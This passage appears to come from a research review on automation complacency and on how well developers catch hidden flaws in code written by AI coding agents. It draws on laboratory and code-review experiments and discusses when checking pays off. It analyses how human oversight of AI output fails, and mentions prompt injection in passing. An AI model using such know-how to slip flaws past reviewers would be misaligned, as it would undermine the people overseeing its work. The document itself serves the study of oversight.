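| Other tasks compete for attention | Yes: the developer does something else while the agent works |
| The automation seems highly reliable | Yes: most finished work runs and passes its tests |
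| Its reliability seems steady | Often, though less so after a change of model or of task |
| Failures are rare | Visible ones are; hidden flaws may be common |
| The person must watch continuously | No: the finished work can wait |
| The person has only seconds to respond | No: review can take hours or days |

A busy person in the 1993 experiment could miss a stray pointer by looking away at the wrong moment, but nobody can miss a flaw in a file that way, because the flaw stays there. Any part of the laboratory effect that came from bad timing should therefore disappear, though people's reluctance to spend effort on checks that seem pointless could remain.

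More time also helps only if people use it. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, describe how programmers moved from face-to-face inspections to reviewing each other's changes online, generally within hours to a day. They argue that AI assistants now produce code faster than people can review it, making review a bottleneck. A reviewer with a day to respond and 30 changes waiting may be nearly as pressed as someone watching gauges. That pressure would come from the queue, so a team could relieve it by accepting fewer changes.

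The more basic problem is that the model fits the person's task poorly. In the model, failures happen because people withdraw their attention, but paying more attention to the file function wouldn't by itself give a developer the idea of trying two dots in a file path.

### How strong the two loops are

Parasuraman and Manzey's review left open the relative strength of the two loops. Manzey and colleagues measured this in their second experiment with the simulated spacecraft, in which 88 engineering students repaired faults using the diagnostic aid. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before a final wrong one.

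Nine of the 44 students who hadn't seen the aid fail before followed the wrong diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had seen one failure (4.5%). In the two-hour sessions, students who had experienced the early failure also looked up more of the readings they needed (97.4%, compared with 92.0% for the others). Their trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking didn't decline.

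So the corrective loop is strong, but the results didn't support the first loop. A longer run of successes had no significant effect on how many students followed the wrong diagnosis. Among those with no early failure, 6 of 22 followed it after five successes and 3 of 22 after twenty, a difference in the opposite direction from what learned carelessness predicts. Trust rose during the long sessions, but checking didn't fall significantly.

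This is a problem for the claim that people get more careless with every flawed function they accept, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that people start out a little careless and stay that way until a failure they notice makes them more careful. If so, hidden errors are harmful because they don't prompt that correction, and their number matters less. Manzey and colleagues cautioned that such effects usually develop over months or years at work, which a laboratory session can't reproduce. Twenty successes are also few compared with the hundreds that a regular user of a coding agent might see.

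The early failure in this experiment was visible. When a student ordered the wrong repair, the alarm stayed red, so even students who accepted the bad diagnosis learned it was wrong. With a hidden error, the alarm would have turned green after the wrong repair, which did not happen in any of the four groups.

A visible failure also probably does not teach people to look for hidden ones. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people on a simulation with an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms became less complacent about alarms and made fewer omission errors, but they were no less complacent about diagnoses and followed wrong ones just as readily. They seem to have learned about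 the specific kind of failure they had experienced. By analogy, a crash might teach a developer to run the program before accepting it, but not to check its file paths.

If people do learn so narrowly, the corrective loop is even weaker against hidden flaws than the model suggests. But the 100-task example is then much less convincing, because it depends on developers looking less hard for hidden flaws when they see fewer visible failures. That can't happen if visible failures never made them look for hidden flaws.

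Dissanayake and colleagues provide the only direct evidence on this point from a coding agent. Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A visible failure may therefore make people more alert to hidden flaws, but only briefly. The evidence is thin because only six people did those 11 tasks, and participants overall caught silent defects at about the same rate before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

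If alertness wears off after one task, the developer in the example would be alert for about four tasks in 100 with the first agent and about one in 100 with the better agent. They would be careless nearly all the time with either agent, so the upgrade would make only a small difference.

### Users who know that flaws can hide

A developer who knows that security holes give no signal could refuse to count a month without visible problems as evidence that there are no holes. So learned carelessness about hidden errors depends on a mistake in reasoning, and the size of that mistake can be calculated.

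If an agent leaves a hidden flaw in 4% of its tasks, and only one flaw in ten comes to light within a few months, the chance of hearing about none after 100 tasks is about 67% (0.996^100). For an agent that never leaves flaws, the chance is 100%. Hearing about none is therefore only 1.5 times as likely with the flawless agent, so it is hardly evidence that an agent is flawless. A developer who assumes that every flaw would have come to light by now puts the flawed agent's chance at about 1.7% (0.96^100), and so believes that hearing about none is 59 times as likely with the flawless agent.

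Someone who avoids this mistake has no reason to relax as weeks pass without a visible error. But knowing about the mistake may not be enough. Reichenbach and colleagues, reporting the same experiment, write that all 88 students had practiced diagnosing faults by hand for about four hours and passed a test. The experimenters told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to cross-check every diagnosis before confirming it. One in five of those who hadn't yet seen the aid fail still followed its wrong diagnosis.

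But four in five did not. The warning and the training together seem to have kept most people careful, and experiencing a failure then helped most of the rest. These results are better than we would expect if apparent success reliably overrode what people know. The students also knew exactly which readings to look up, whereas a developer who hears a general warning about security flaws still has to decide what to check.

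### Who applies the argument to AI agents

Several writers in 2025 and 2026 have applied parts of this argument to AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI systems that write, defend and attack software, cites Parasuraman and Manzey for the claim that people who oversee a system that is usually right stop checking it properly. It adds that an agent can patch a flaw in seconds, so a human approval step becomes a bottleneck and companies will remove it. It proposes putting people where they can oversee competently, because adding them everywhere would speed up the complacency. The paper also repeats Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that complacency is hard to reduce through training and instruction. That may be too pessimistic, given how much experiencing a single failure helped in Manzey and colleagues' experiment.

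*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) comes closest to the view that hidden errors make complacency worse. It concerns models that, when given a specific task, leave out safety-critical signals they would otherwise report. It argues that high benchmark scores lead people to trust such a model, and that its silent omissions then go unchallenged. For example, a doctor whose AI leaves out a finding is unlikely to notice it on their own. The evidence that people respond this way comes from older research on automation.

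*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) suggests that people may learn less about judging for themselves from an assistant that is always right than from one known to err, because they can sensibly copy the first assistant's answers without checking them. This "accuracy paradox" could occur even if a correct explanation followed every answer. An agent with hidden flaws would be worse, since users might copy it just as readily although it was sometimes wrong, and they would get no correct explanation afterward.

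Learned carelessness can also spread through a whole organization. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recommended an essay by Johann Rehberger on the "normalization of deviance" in AI. Diane Vaughan's phrase describes organizations that relax their safety standards, get away with it and gradually make the relaxed standard part of their culture. People have partly blamed this for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Willison was concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI will read. He asked whether anyone would care before an attack caused serious economic damage, and the same question applies to accidental flaws. A developer who joins a team that only skims agent-written code before approving it may adopt the habit without having experienced the run of successes that produced it.

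## The view that checking less is a sensible use of time

A developer who accepts an agent's code after a short look, and later learns that it had a security hole, may still have made a reasonable decision. The psychologist Neville Moray raised this objection to research on complacency in two papers, *Attention and Complacency* (2000), written with Toshiyuki Inagaki, and *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour* (2003). Researchers had counted the failures that people missed and called those people complacent. Moray and Inagaki replied that nobody can say people check too little without first working out how much they should check.

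### How much looking is enough

An operator with several displays to watch can look at only one at a time, so each display goes unwatched for a while, however well the operator divides their attention. It makes sense to check the system that fails least often the least, and a system that never failed would not need checking. When a very reliable system does fail, the operator may well be looking at something else and miss the failure without having done anything wrong.

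For Moray, an operator is complacent only if they check less often than the best strategy requires. He called an operator who follows that strategy "eutactic", from the Greek for well ordered, and one who checks more often than necessary "skeptical". Checking too often is also a mistake, because it takes time from other work, but accident investigators rarely hear about it.

In the 1993 experiment with the engine gauges, a stray pointer lasted ten seconds. If a glance was enough to recognize one, someone who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would catch a third of the computer's failures, about the same share as people with the steady computer caught. The better steady computer missed two malfunctions in ten minutes, so that person would make about 30 glances for each failure they caught. Catching every failure would take 60 glances in ten minutes from someone who also had to steer and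 manage fuel. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much a missed engine fault matters compared with a drifting target, which the detection rate doesn't measure.

Moray and Inagaki also objected to the word "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an aviation consultancy's article on safety investigations, quotes their complaint that calling people complacent blames them for behavior that "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". The article describes a review in which British rail investigators classed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of accidents and near misses involving track workers, going back to 2005. Aerossurance warns that the phrase may have been a convenient label. The figure also leaves out days when nothing went wrong. In one near miss, a team walked back along a line while trains were running because they had done so safely earlier that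 day. Other teams may have done the same on quiet lines without investigators ever hearing about it.

### The sampling theorem and its limits

Moray and Inagaki used the sampling theorem from communications engineering to quantify the best strategy. John Senders had applied the theorem in the 1960s to people watching instruments. Under the theorem, reconstructing a changing signal takes at least two readings per cycle of the signal's highest frequency. If a pointer's fastest swing takes 20 seconds from one side to the other and back, someone has to look at it at least every ten seconds. A person who looked only every 20 seconds would find the pointer in the same place each time and might conclude that it hadn't moved.

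As Moray wanted, this standard doesn't depend on whether anything went wrong. But it sets the same checking rate for a gauge on a coffee machine as for one on a reactor if their pointers move equally fast. It ignores the time a look takes and the value of what the person sees. Ten gauges that each need a one-second look every ten seconds would take up all of someone's time. The theorem is even less useful for an agent's finished code, which doesn't change while it waits for review, so a single look would meet the standard, however short or careless.

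Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to fix part of this problem. They assigned a penalty to the way people divided their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and worked out which strategy had the lowest penalty. That strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which counts against the idea that monitoring should match reliability.

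The 1993 experiment suggests one way this can happen. Suppose each extra glance catches an equal share of the failures, up to one glance every ten seconds, or 60 in ten minutes. Then the person should make all 60 glances if each is worth the effort, and none otherwise. With two failures in ten minutes, the glances are worthwhile if missing a failure is worse than making 30 glances. With seven failures, the threshold falls to about nine glances. So if a miss is worse than 30 glances, the best strategy with either computer is to make all 60.

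When Bagheri and Jamieson applied their model to earlier data, people with consistently reliable automation had less efficient monitoring habits than other people, but they became more efficient over time. The researchers concluded that this didn't fit complacency. These people may still have monitored badly, since their habits were still less efficient than other people's, but the result makes growing carelessness a less likely reason.

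### A cost rule for finished work

For delegated work, a simple rule can replace the sampling theorem. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the work has a hidden flaw, d is the chance that the check finds a flaw if there is one, L is the loss avoided by finding it now, and c is the cost of the check. The left side is the average loss that one check prevents.

Suppose 4% of an agent's finished tasks have a hidden flaw, roughly as in the earlier example of 100 tasks, and that spending 20 minutes reviewing each task catches 40% of those flaws. About one review in 63 then finds a flaw, so the developer spends about 21 hours reviewing per flaw found. Reviewing is worth the time only if finding a flaw saves more than 21 hours.

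| Chance of a hidden flaw (p) | Chance that the review finds it (d) | Reviews per flaw found | Reviewing pays if the loss avoided (L) exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40% | 63 | 21 hours |
| 4% | 90% | 28 | 9 hours |
| 1% | 40% | 250 | 83 hours |

By this rule, a developer can sensibly skip reviewing an internal script that a colleague could repair in an afternoon, even though one in 25 such scripts is flawed. Under the same rule, the developer should review the file function, because a stranger could use it to read files all over the server.

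The last row of the table shows how someone can apply the rule correctly and still check too little because their estimate of p is too low. Suppose a flaw wastes 50 hours and the true value of p is 4%, so reviewing saves time overall. A developer who believes that p is 1%, perhaps because most of the agent's flaws are still undiscovered, will decide not to review. Each skipped review then saves 20 minutes but loses 48 minutes on average, for a net loss of about 47 hours over 100 tasks.

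In a 2012 conference paper that Aerossurance discusses, Gemma Innes-Jones of LR Scandpower recommended dropping the label "complacency" for a similar reason. She preferred to ask whether a person had failed to perceive a risk or had perceived and accepted it. In terms of the rule, a person who fails to perceive the risk has underestimated p or L, and better information might change their behavior. A person who accepts it has estimated both correctly and doesn't think the check is worth making.

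The rule applies to one check at a time, and each repeated check is worth less than the one before. After a review that finds nothing, the chance that the function has a flaw falls from 4% to about 2.4%. A second review of the same kind is then worth the time only if L exceeds about 34 hours, even if it is as good as the first at finding what remains. A short test for one known hazard may be a much better use of time. Trying a path with two dots takes perhaps two minutes. If 1% of such functions have that flaw and the test finds it nine times in ten, the test is worth the time whenever L exceeds about four hours.

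Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that, besides time, a check may need scarce expertise, a realistic copy of the live system or another team's cooperation. A test that takes one command to run can still use a lot of the organization's resources.

### Late losses and other people's losses

When errors stay hidden, L is hard to estimate because it is the difference between the time a company would lose to a flaw now and the time it would lose later. A flaw that stays in the code for a year usually takes longer to repair, since colleagues write other code that relies on it and the developer forgets how it worked. An attacker also has longer to find it. But the company may retire the code before the flaw does any harm, or a later test may catch it. If a security hole would take up 500 hours but has only a one-in-ten chance of causing trouble, L is about 50 hours.

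Rare disasters can largely determine the result of this calculation. If one hidden flaw in 1,000 leads to a breach that takes 50,000 hours to deal with, this alone adds 50 hours to L, which is enough to justify the 20-minute review. A developer who accepted ten tasks a day without review would cause such a breach about once in ten years. Most developers would therefore have no experience of one, and would have to rely on other people's accounts to take the risk seriously.

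Delay also affects who bears the loss. Suppose a flaw will do 200 hours' worth of damage, with 150 falling on customers, 40 on colleagues who clean up and 10 on the developer who accepted it, and that a review is worthwhile when the damage exceeds 21 hours. A developer who counts only their own losses would skip the review, while the company, which would lose 50 hours of its staff's time, should want it done. The customers would lose the most but have no say in the decision. If the developer changes jobs before anyone discovers the flaw, they avoid even their 10 hours of the loss.

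So checking less can be sensible for the person who does the checking and bad for everyone else. A more attentive developer with the same incentives would make the same choice. If a company rewards developers for finishing tasks and never tells them about the flaws they let through, it should expect quick reviews even from those who estimate p perfectly. Moray and Inagaki's remark about poor systems design fits this case.

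### Experiments with a known set of checks

Manzey and colleagues in Berlin gave the best reply to Moray by building the independent standard he had demanded. In their simulated spacecraft, only nine faults could occur, and each had its own symptoms in the tank levels, gas flows and graphs. Each reading stayed covered until a participant clicked on it, and then it appeared for ten seconds. The computer's log therefore recorded which readings each person had looked at before ordering a repair.

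The researchers worked out in advance which readings were needed to confirm or reject each diagnosis. The simplest faults took two readings, and others took three or four. The hardest took two readings plus two test interventions in the system. They also made a longer list of readings that were relevant but not strictly necessary. They scored participants by the share of a list they covered, so a person could score badly even when the aid's diagnosis was right.

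By this measure, many people checked too little. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment on missed alarms, participants looked at an average of 60% of the relevant readings, and 74% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis at the end. During the first nine faults, when the aid made no mistakes, participants who later followed the wrong diagnosis were already looking at only 49% of the relevant readings, while those who later rejected it looked at 89%.

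The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues gave a more favorable picture of people's checking. Of the 56 engineering students, 42 worked with one of three versions of the aid and 14 worked without one. Those with an aid looked at 93.5% of the necessary readings, and this share didn't fall over two hours of work. They looked at fewer of the readings that were relevant but not necessary, which the researchers described as an optimization. They also skipped more when checking was laborious, covering 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. Someone trying to use their time sensibly might do the same.

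The list of necessary readings has a weakness as a standard, because it specifies what a person must look at to be sure of a diagnosis, and being sure may not be worth the effort. In this experiment the aid was wrong once in 19 faults. People with the most highly automated version took about 21 seconds from the alarm to the correct repair order, so a check probably took them 20 seconds at most. Under the cost rule, if a full check always exposed a wrong diagnosis, it would be worthwhile only when following a wrong diagnosis took up more than about six minutes. In the simulation, people who followed a wrong diagnosis had to diagnose the fault again and control the system by hand until a second, one-minute repair was complete.

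A participant who cared only about their own time could therefore have had a decent argument for skipping the check. The argument would be weaker on a real spacecraft, where L would include the crew's air supply. The experimenters had also explicitly warned everyone to check the diagnoses, so participants who didn't were not following their instructions, even if checking wasn't worth their time.

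How much people checked depended on which failures they had met in training. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from 2006 in which some participants experienced wrong diagnoses during training, while others only heard that failures might occur. The first group checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. Experiencing missed alarms in training, as described earlier, made people more careful only about alarms. When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 80% of those who had only heard about failures didn't respond in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. At the second missed fault, the figures were 22% and 18%.

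Moray could have accepted all of this. A wrong diagnosis is much stronger evidence than a missed alarm that diagnoses can be wrong, so people may have been revising their estimates sensibly. But everyone had already been warned. If the people who had only heard about failures were deciding how much to check by comparing the time it took with the risk of an error, most of them gave the warning too little weight.

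### Looking without seeing

Saving time can justify skipping a check, but not making the check and taking nothing in. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 18 of the 42 people with an aid followed it when it finally gave a wrong diagnosis. The fault wasn't hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 people working without an aid got it right. Seven of the 18 had skipped necessary readings. The other 11 had looked at all the necessary readings, which plainly contradicted the diagnosis.

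People who caught the error spent longer on each reading once the readings stopped matching the diagnosis, while those who missed it kept the same pace as when the aid had been right.

In their second experiment, Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, which was wrong, and asked what the student had seen. Eleven of the 88 students followed the diagnosis, and six of these hadn't made all the necessary checks. Four others had made them but couldn't report the results correctly. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, although the reading they had opened showed that it was much too low. The remaining student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway and couldn't give a clear reason. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling what they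 had checked.

A standard that counts only how often people look would class the participants who opened every necessary reading as eutactic. By the cost rule they were wasting their time, because they spent it on checks that had almost no chance of finding anything. No value of L makes that worthwhile. Someone might sensibly decide to save the effort of thinking about a reading, but then they would do better not to open it at all. Perhaps these participants kept clicking because the experimenters had told them to check. A company that requires a second person to approve every change could likewise end up with reviewers who open changes without thinking about them.

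These are small numbers, and the proportions varied a lot. Among the people who followed a wrong diagnosis, the share who had looked at everything necessary was 20% in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, 45% in the one that Reichenbach and colleagues report, and 61% in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues. Looking at the necessary information without noticing that the diagnosis is wrong is common enough to matter, but these results don't show whether it accounts for more errors than skipped checks do.

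### Work with no agreed list of checks

The Berlin researchers could list the necessary readings because they had built the spacecraft and knew everything that could go wrong with it. Nobody has such a list for a new piece of code. A developer who reads the file function, runs its tests and tries a few ordinary paths may have done everything a sensible colleague would have asked for. Once somebody finds the hole, it is easy to name the check that would have caught it, but Moray and Inagaki objected to that kind of hindsight.

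Programmers can settle some questions automatically. Jarmak's examples are compilers, which reject certain kinds of error, and tests that automatically generate cases a reviewer wouldn't think of. But tests leave gaps, and tests written by an agent can repeat the mistaken assumptions in its code. If a change is large and its tests are weak, the reviewer has to piece together what the code does across many files, which takes much more work than accepting the change. Jarmak expects shallow reviews in that situation, which also follows from the cost rule.

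A team can still agree on a list of checks for a particular hazard. For a change to a system's access rules, Jarmak suggests testing a range of users and the actions the system should deny them. For code that opens files, the list could include a path with two dots and a symbolic link leading out of the permitted folder. If the developer skips half of such a list, their colleagues can call the review inadequate without waiting for a breach, as the Berlin researchers did with unopened readings. However, the list covers only the hazards somebody thought of, and the team still has to decide whether each check is worth the time it takes.

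Where code review has no such list of necessary checks, the Berlin finding that people skip them doesn't carry over well, because nobody can say which checks a developer left out. The finding that people look at information without taking it in is easier to apply, because it requires only that the reviewer had the decisive line on the screen and would have understood it if they had thought about it. The spacecraft students' training made it fair to assume they would have understood, but nobody can assume that about a developer who reads the line that checks for "/safedir" and moves on.

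## The view that reviewers lack knowledge rather than attention

On this view, most hidden flaws get through review because the reviewer sees them but doesn't recognize them as flaws, so more time or suspicion would not help. For example, a developer who had never heard of path traversal would not recognize the flaw in the file function.

Parasuraman and Manzey exclude from their model anyone who lacks the knowledge to verify what the automated system did. If most people who review an agent's code lack that knowledge, the research on complacency applies to only a minority of the flaws that reviewers miss.

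### The missing ceiling

Laboratory researchers could attribute misses to attention because they knew how well people did without distractions. In the 1993 flight simulation, people who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly every failure, and Skitka and colleagues' students caught 97% without an aid. Because people did so well under these conditions, almost any drop in performance must come from the other tasks or from the aid.

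The ceiling also limits how much damage complacency can do. It can lower the detection rate by up to 97 percentage points for someone who would catch 97% of failures when fully attentive, but by at most 20 points for a reviewer who would miss 80% of security flaws even when fully attentive. So we need to know what share of flaws people find in code review without AI.

### How many planted flaws reviewers find

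Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations. The researchers had written the code and planted a security flaw in it. For 80 reviewers, the flaw allowed SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database code where the program expects something like an employee number, and the database runs it. The other 66 reviewed a version that accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which a user could exploit.

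After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Sixty people never found it.

In a second experiment, *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues gave 150 people 160 lines of code for registering users of a website. The code had two flaws. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it scrambled passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. The researchers told everyone to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests, as an agent's submitted work usually does. They gave 33 people no further guidance, told 41 that they were interested in security issues, and gave the rest the same security instruction and a checklist.

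| Planted flaw | Found with no mention of security | Found after a mention of security |
|---|---|---|
| Negative number accepted | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Password written to a log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Passwords scrambled with MD5 | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

In the first two rows, the same people looked twice, and the right-hand column includes those who found the flaw the first time. The last two rows compare separate groups.

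None of these figures is close to 97%. The highest is for SQL injection, which appears in textbooks and a popular web comic, yet one in five reviewers still missed it after a warning.

The participants were volunteers who earned a five-dollar donation to charity, and they might have tried harder with code from their own workplace. But more than two thirds of the people who opened the second experiment quit before the end, so those who finished may have been unusually motivated.

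Studies of real projects also suggest that reviewers catch few security flaws. *SeRe* (2026), which presents a collection of security-related code reviews, summarizes several of these studies. In Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, only about 1% of reviewers' comments concerned security. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers often flagged resource leaks but often missed SQL injection, which most people caught in the vacation code. SQL injection may be harder to see in a large project than in the 137 lines of that code.

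### What a mention of security changes

Telling reviewers to think about security doesn't teach them what MD5 is, so those who find a flaw only after the instruction presumably had the knowledge already and weren't using it. In the website experiment, people missed 88% of the flaws without the instruction and 46% with it, a reduction of a little under half. The detection rate therefore rose from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times. Braz and colleagues describe detection as eight times as likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

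This seriously weakens the view that missing knowledge explains nearly everything. But it also gives little support to the theory of complacency, since these reviewers had no automation to trust and no second task. They were reading the code but looking for other things, and one said they had been concentrating on structure and readability.

The misses that remained after the instruction had different causes for the two flaws. Most reviewers who explained why they missed MD5 said they lacked knowledge or experience. For the password in the log, more reviewers said they had overlooked it. People's explanations of their own mistakes aren't very reliable, but other data from the experiment support them here. Reviewers who took longer and had fewer interruptions were more likely to catch the logged password, while neither factor made a significant difference for MD5.

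A patient reader can trace the password through the code to a log file, but can't learn from the code that attackers know how to break MD5. Spotting the vulnerability in the file function also requires outside knowledge, because the code doesn't explain how an operating system interprets two dots in a file path.

The vacation experiment also helps separate the two explanations, because the researchers had planted an ordinary bug in the code as well as the security flaw. About half of the participants found the bug. If people missed the flaw because they were careless in general, those who found the bug should have found the flaw more often than those who missed it. Braz and colleagues found no significant relationship, though a sample of 146 people could have been too small to detect a modest one.

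### Judging somebody else's finished code

A reviewer can compare code with its requirements, but often nobody wrote down the requirement that matters for security. No manager thinks to specify that an employee can't take minus five days of vacation. If whoever wrote the tests had only ordinary requests in mind, the tests won't include that case either, and the reviewer has to think of the attack.

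Braz and colleagues think this is why reviewers caught the two flaws in the vacation code at such different rates, even though both came from a failure to check input. People remember SQL injection as a story about an attacker, and seeing a database query reminds them of it. They have no such story about negative numbers. Many of those who still missed the negative number after the warning blamed inattention, and fewer blamed a lack of knowledge. They knew that negative numbers exist but didn't think of trying one, and it is hard to say whether that is a lack of knowledge or of attention.

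Reviewers also see only the part of a system that has changed, and have to guess about the rest. In the website experiment, one person who missed the MD5 flaw thought another part of the software could change the setting. Another assumed that someone else would assess security separately. Either assumption could be correct at a real company. If a colleague wrote the code, the reviewer can at least ask what they had in mind, but the developer who delegated the file function to an agent may be the only person who has ever looked at it.

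Larger changes make this guessing harder. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), by Paul and colleagues, compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect in Google's Chromium OS with others that missed one. Reviews were less likely to catch a defect when they covered more directories, according to the summary in *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024). They were more likely to catch one when they lasted longer. The second result appears to favor attention as the explanation, but catching a defect may itself lengthen a review, because the author then has to fix it.

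### Whether complacency explains anything

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used automation-induced complacency as their leading example of a "folk model", an everyday notion that passes for a scientific explanation. They argued that researchers who use such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into things they can measure, that nothing could prove the models wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to rely less on inferred states of mind and study what people do.

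Code review shows how the second charge could apply, since we can call a developer complacent however long they review the file function before approving it. If they spend two minutes, we can say they barely looked, and if they spend an hour, we can say they looked without taking anything in.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that the critics had ignored a large body of experiments. They defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, arguing that researchers can measure all three through behavior, bodily signals and self-reports, and can prove claims about them wrong. They also held that these states are distinct from performance, so measuring one does more than rename a good or bad result. Complacency was not one of the three, though it had been Dekker and Hollnagel's main example.

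The Berlin experiments with the simulated spacecraft offer a better defense of the concept of complacency. Manzey and colleagues counted the necessary readings that each person left unopened, so someone could miss a wrong diagnosis and still be found to have checked everything. That answers the first two charges fairly well. The third is harder to answer in code review, because the Berlin researchers had trained their participants to understand the readings. Calling a developer complacent for approving the file function assumes that the developer would have understood the problem.

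"Lack of knowledge" also explains nothing if the only evidence for it is the missed flaw. An experimenter could test for the knowledge separately by showing reviewers who missed the flaw the one faulty line and asking what would happen if someone requested "/safedir/../etc/passwd". Those who answered correctly had the knowledge but didn't use it during the review.

### What this view predicts

If reviewers miss errors mostly because they lack knowledge, expertise should matter more than vigilance. A busy security specialist should find more security flaws than a conscientious web designer with a free afternoon, and reducing the designer's other work should help little. If the problem is complacency, reducing that work should help a great deal, as it did for people who had only the gauges to watch.

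The evidence so far fits the prediction about expertise only if expertise is defined narrowly. Years of professional programming made no significant difference in either of the experiments by Braz and colleagues. For some flaws, people did better if they said they actively thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code. In the vacation experiment, people who reviewed code more often also did better. The only person who found the password in the log without any mention of security worked at a bank that sends out warning emails about that mistake.

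The checklist results are some evidence against this view, because a list of things to look for should supply some of the missing knowledge. In the website experiment, one group had a seven-item list tailored to the code and its two flaws. Of the 41 people in that group, 19 found the password in the log and 28 found the MD5 flaw. Neither result was significantly better than with the security instruction alone. One could reply that asking whether the code uses a strong algorithm doesn't help someone who believes that MD5 is strong. In that case, reviewers need more detailed knowledge than a page of reminders can give them.

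The result on interruptions suggests that working without them would help reviewers find some flaws but not others. This is only a correlation, based on people's own reports of interruptions. Neither experiment gave half of the reviewers a competing task, as the flight simulation did, so neither tested the prediction that most clearly separates this view from complacency.

### Working with an assistant

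In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied how AI assistants change when developers think about security. They interviewed 15 professional engineers with one to five years of experience, then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent, which ran a model that is now well out of date. Participants could choose to build a feature for updating user profiles, start a new project, or repair an upload function that mixed up different users' files. None of the task descriptions mentioned security.

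None of the 14 participants asked for security in their first prompt, although they had just been interviewed about it. (One passage in the paper gives the number as 12.) Only two uncovered security problems that nobody had pointed out. One noticed that the profile feature took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other finished the task and then asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it raised a kind of attack he admitted he hadn't thought of.

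Bappy and colleagues conclude that assistants move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it, where it competes with deadlines. They argue that this happens mainly because the tools present programming as getting things to work and people respond accordingly, rather than because people lack knowledge or are careless. The first prompts give this argument some support, since several participants could name common vulnerabilities in the interview and then asked for code without mentioning any.

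But the researchers didn't watch anyone work without an assistant, so they couldn't observe a change. The habit of leaving out security until someone asks for it also predates these assistants. Braz and colleagues describe experiments in which Naiakshina and colleagues had 40 computer science students write code for storing passwords. None of the students whose instructions left out security stored the passwords safely, while 12 of those asked for a secure solution did so to some degree.

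Bappy and colleagues also report no reliable difference between people who entered the profession before AI tools became common and those who entered after, but with only two successes among 14 people, the study could hardly have detected one. They attribute the successes to specific security knowledge and deliberate habits of checking. Knowledge seems to explain the first success. In the second, the agent supplied the knowledge and the engineer only had to ask, so a developer who has never heard of path traversal might still get the file function fixed by asking the right question.

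### How delegation could affect knowledge

Relying on an agent could keep people from using what they know. One engineer told Bappy and colleagues, "I become lazy with AI tools", and said he would overlook things and not read line by line. He thought the productivity gain was worth it. A test of his security knowledge would not reveal this problem. His case looks like ordinary complacency, although it is only one man's account of himself.

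Delegation could also keep people from acquiring the knowledge. If people learn to spot flaws in review by thinking about attacks while writing code, a developer who no longer writes code may never develop the skill. The correlations in the two experiments by Braz and colleagues are compatible with this but don't establish it, because people who care about security may both think about attacks while coding and look for flaws in review. But working with agents also means reviewing more code, and frequent reviewers did better in the vacation experiment. Whether people learn from that practice probably depends on whether they find out what they missed.

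The bank employee knew about passwords in log files because the company had told its staff about the problem. A developer who never hears about the hole in the file function won't learn about two dots from it, and will approve the same check next time, however carefully they read it. An experimenter who tested that developer would find a lack of knowledge, but the developer would lack it partly because their earlier mistakes had stayed hidden.

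## Whether people catch silent defects in a coding agent's work

A developer who misses a flaw in an agent's code may have skipped the check, made the wrong one, or made the right one and misread the result. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' actions in enough detail to tell these cases apart. Their 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, used a coding agent to write short Python functions, some of which contained planted defects. Most rated their own Python as intermediate, and all of them first solved an easy problem without the agent to confirm that they knew the basics.

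### Six tasks with one agent

Each of the six tasks called for one function, such as merging overlapping class times or adding up members' charges. The agent wrote its code straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The function had to pass a supplied set of checks before they could submit it. Participants were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality, and that code could pass them and still break a requirement.

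In each round of three tasks, the agent's first version was correct for one task, silently defective for another and visibly broken for the third. The order varied between participants, but each participant had the same order in both rounds. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had turned out, then started the second round with new tasks.

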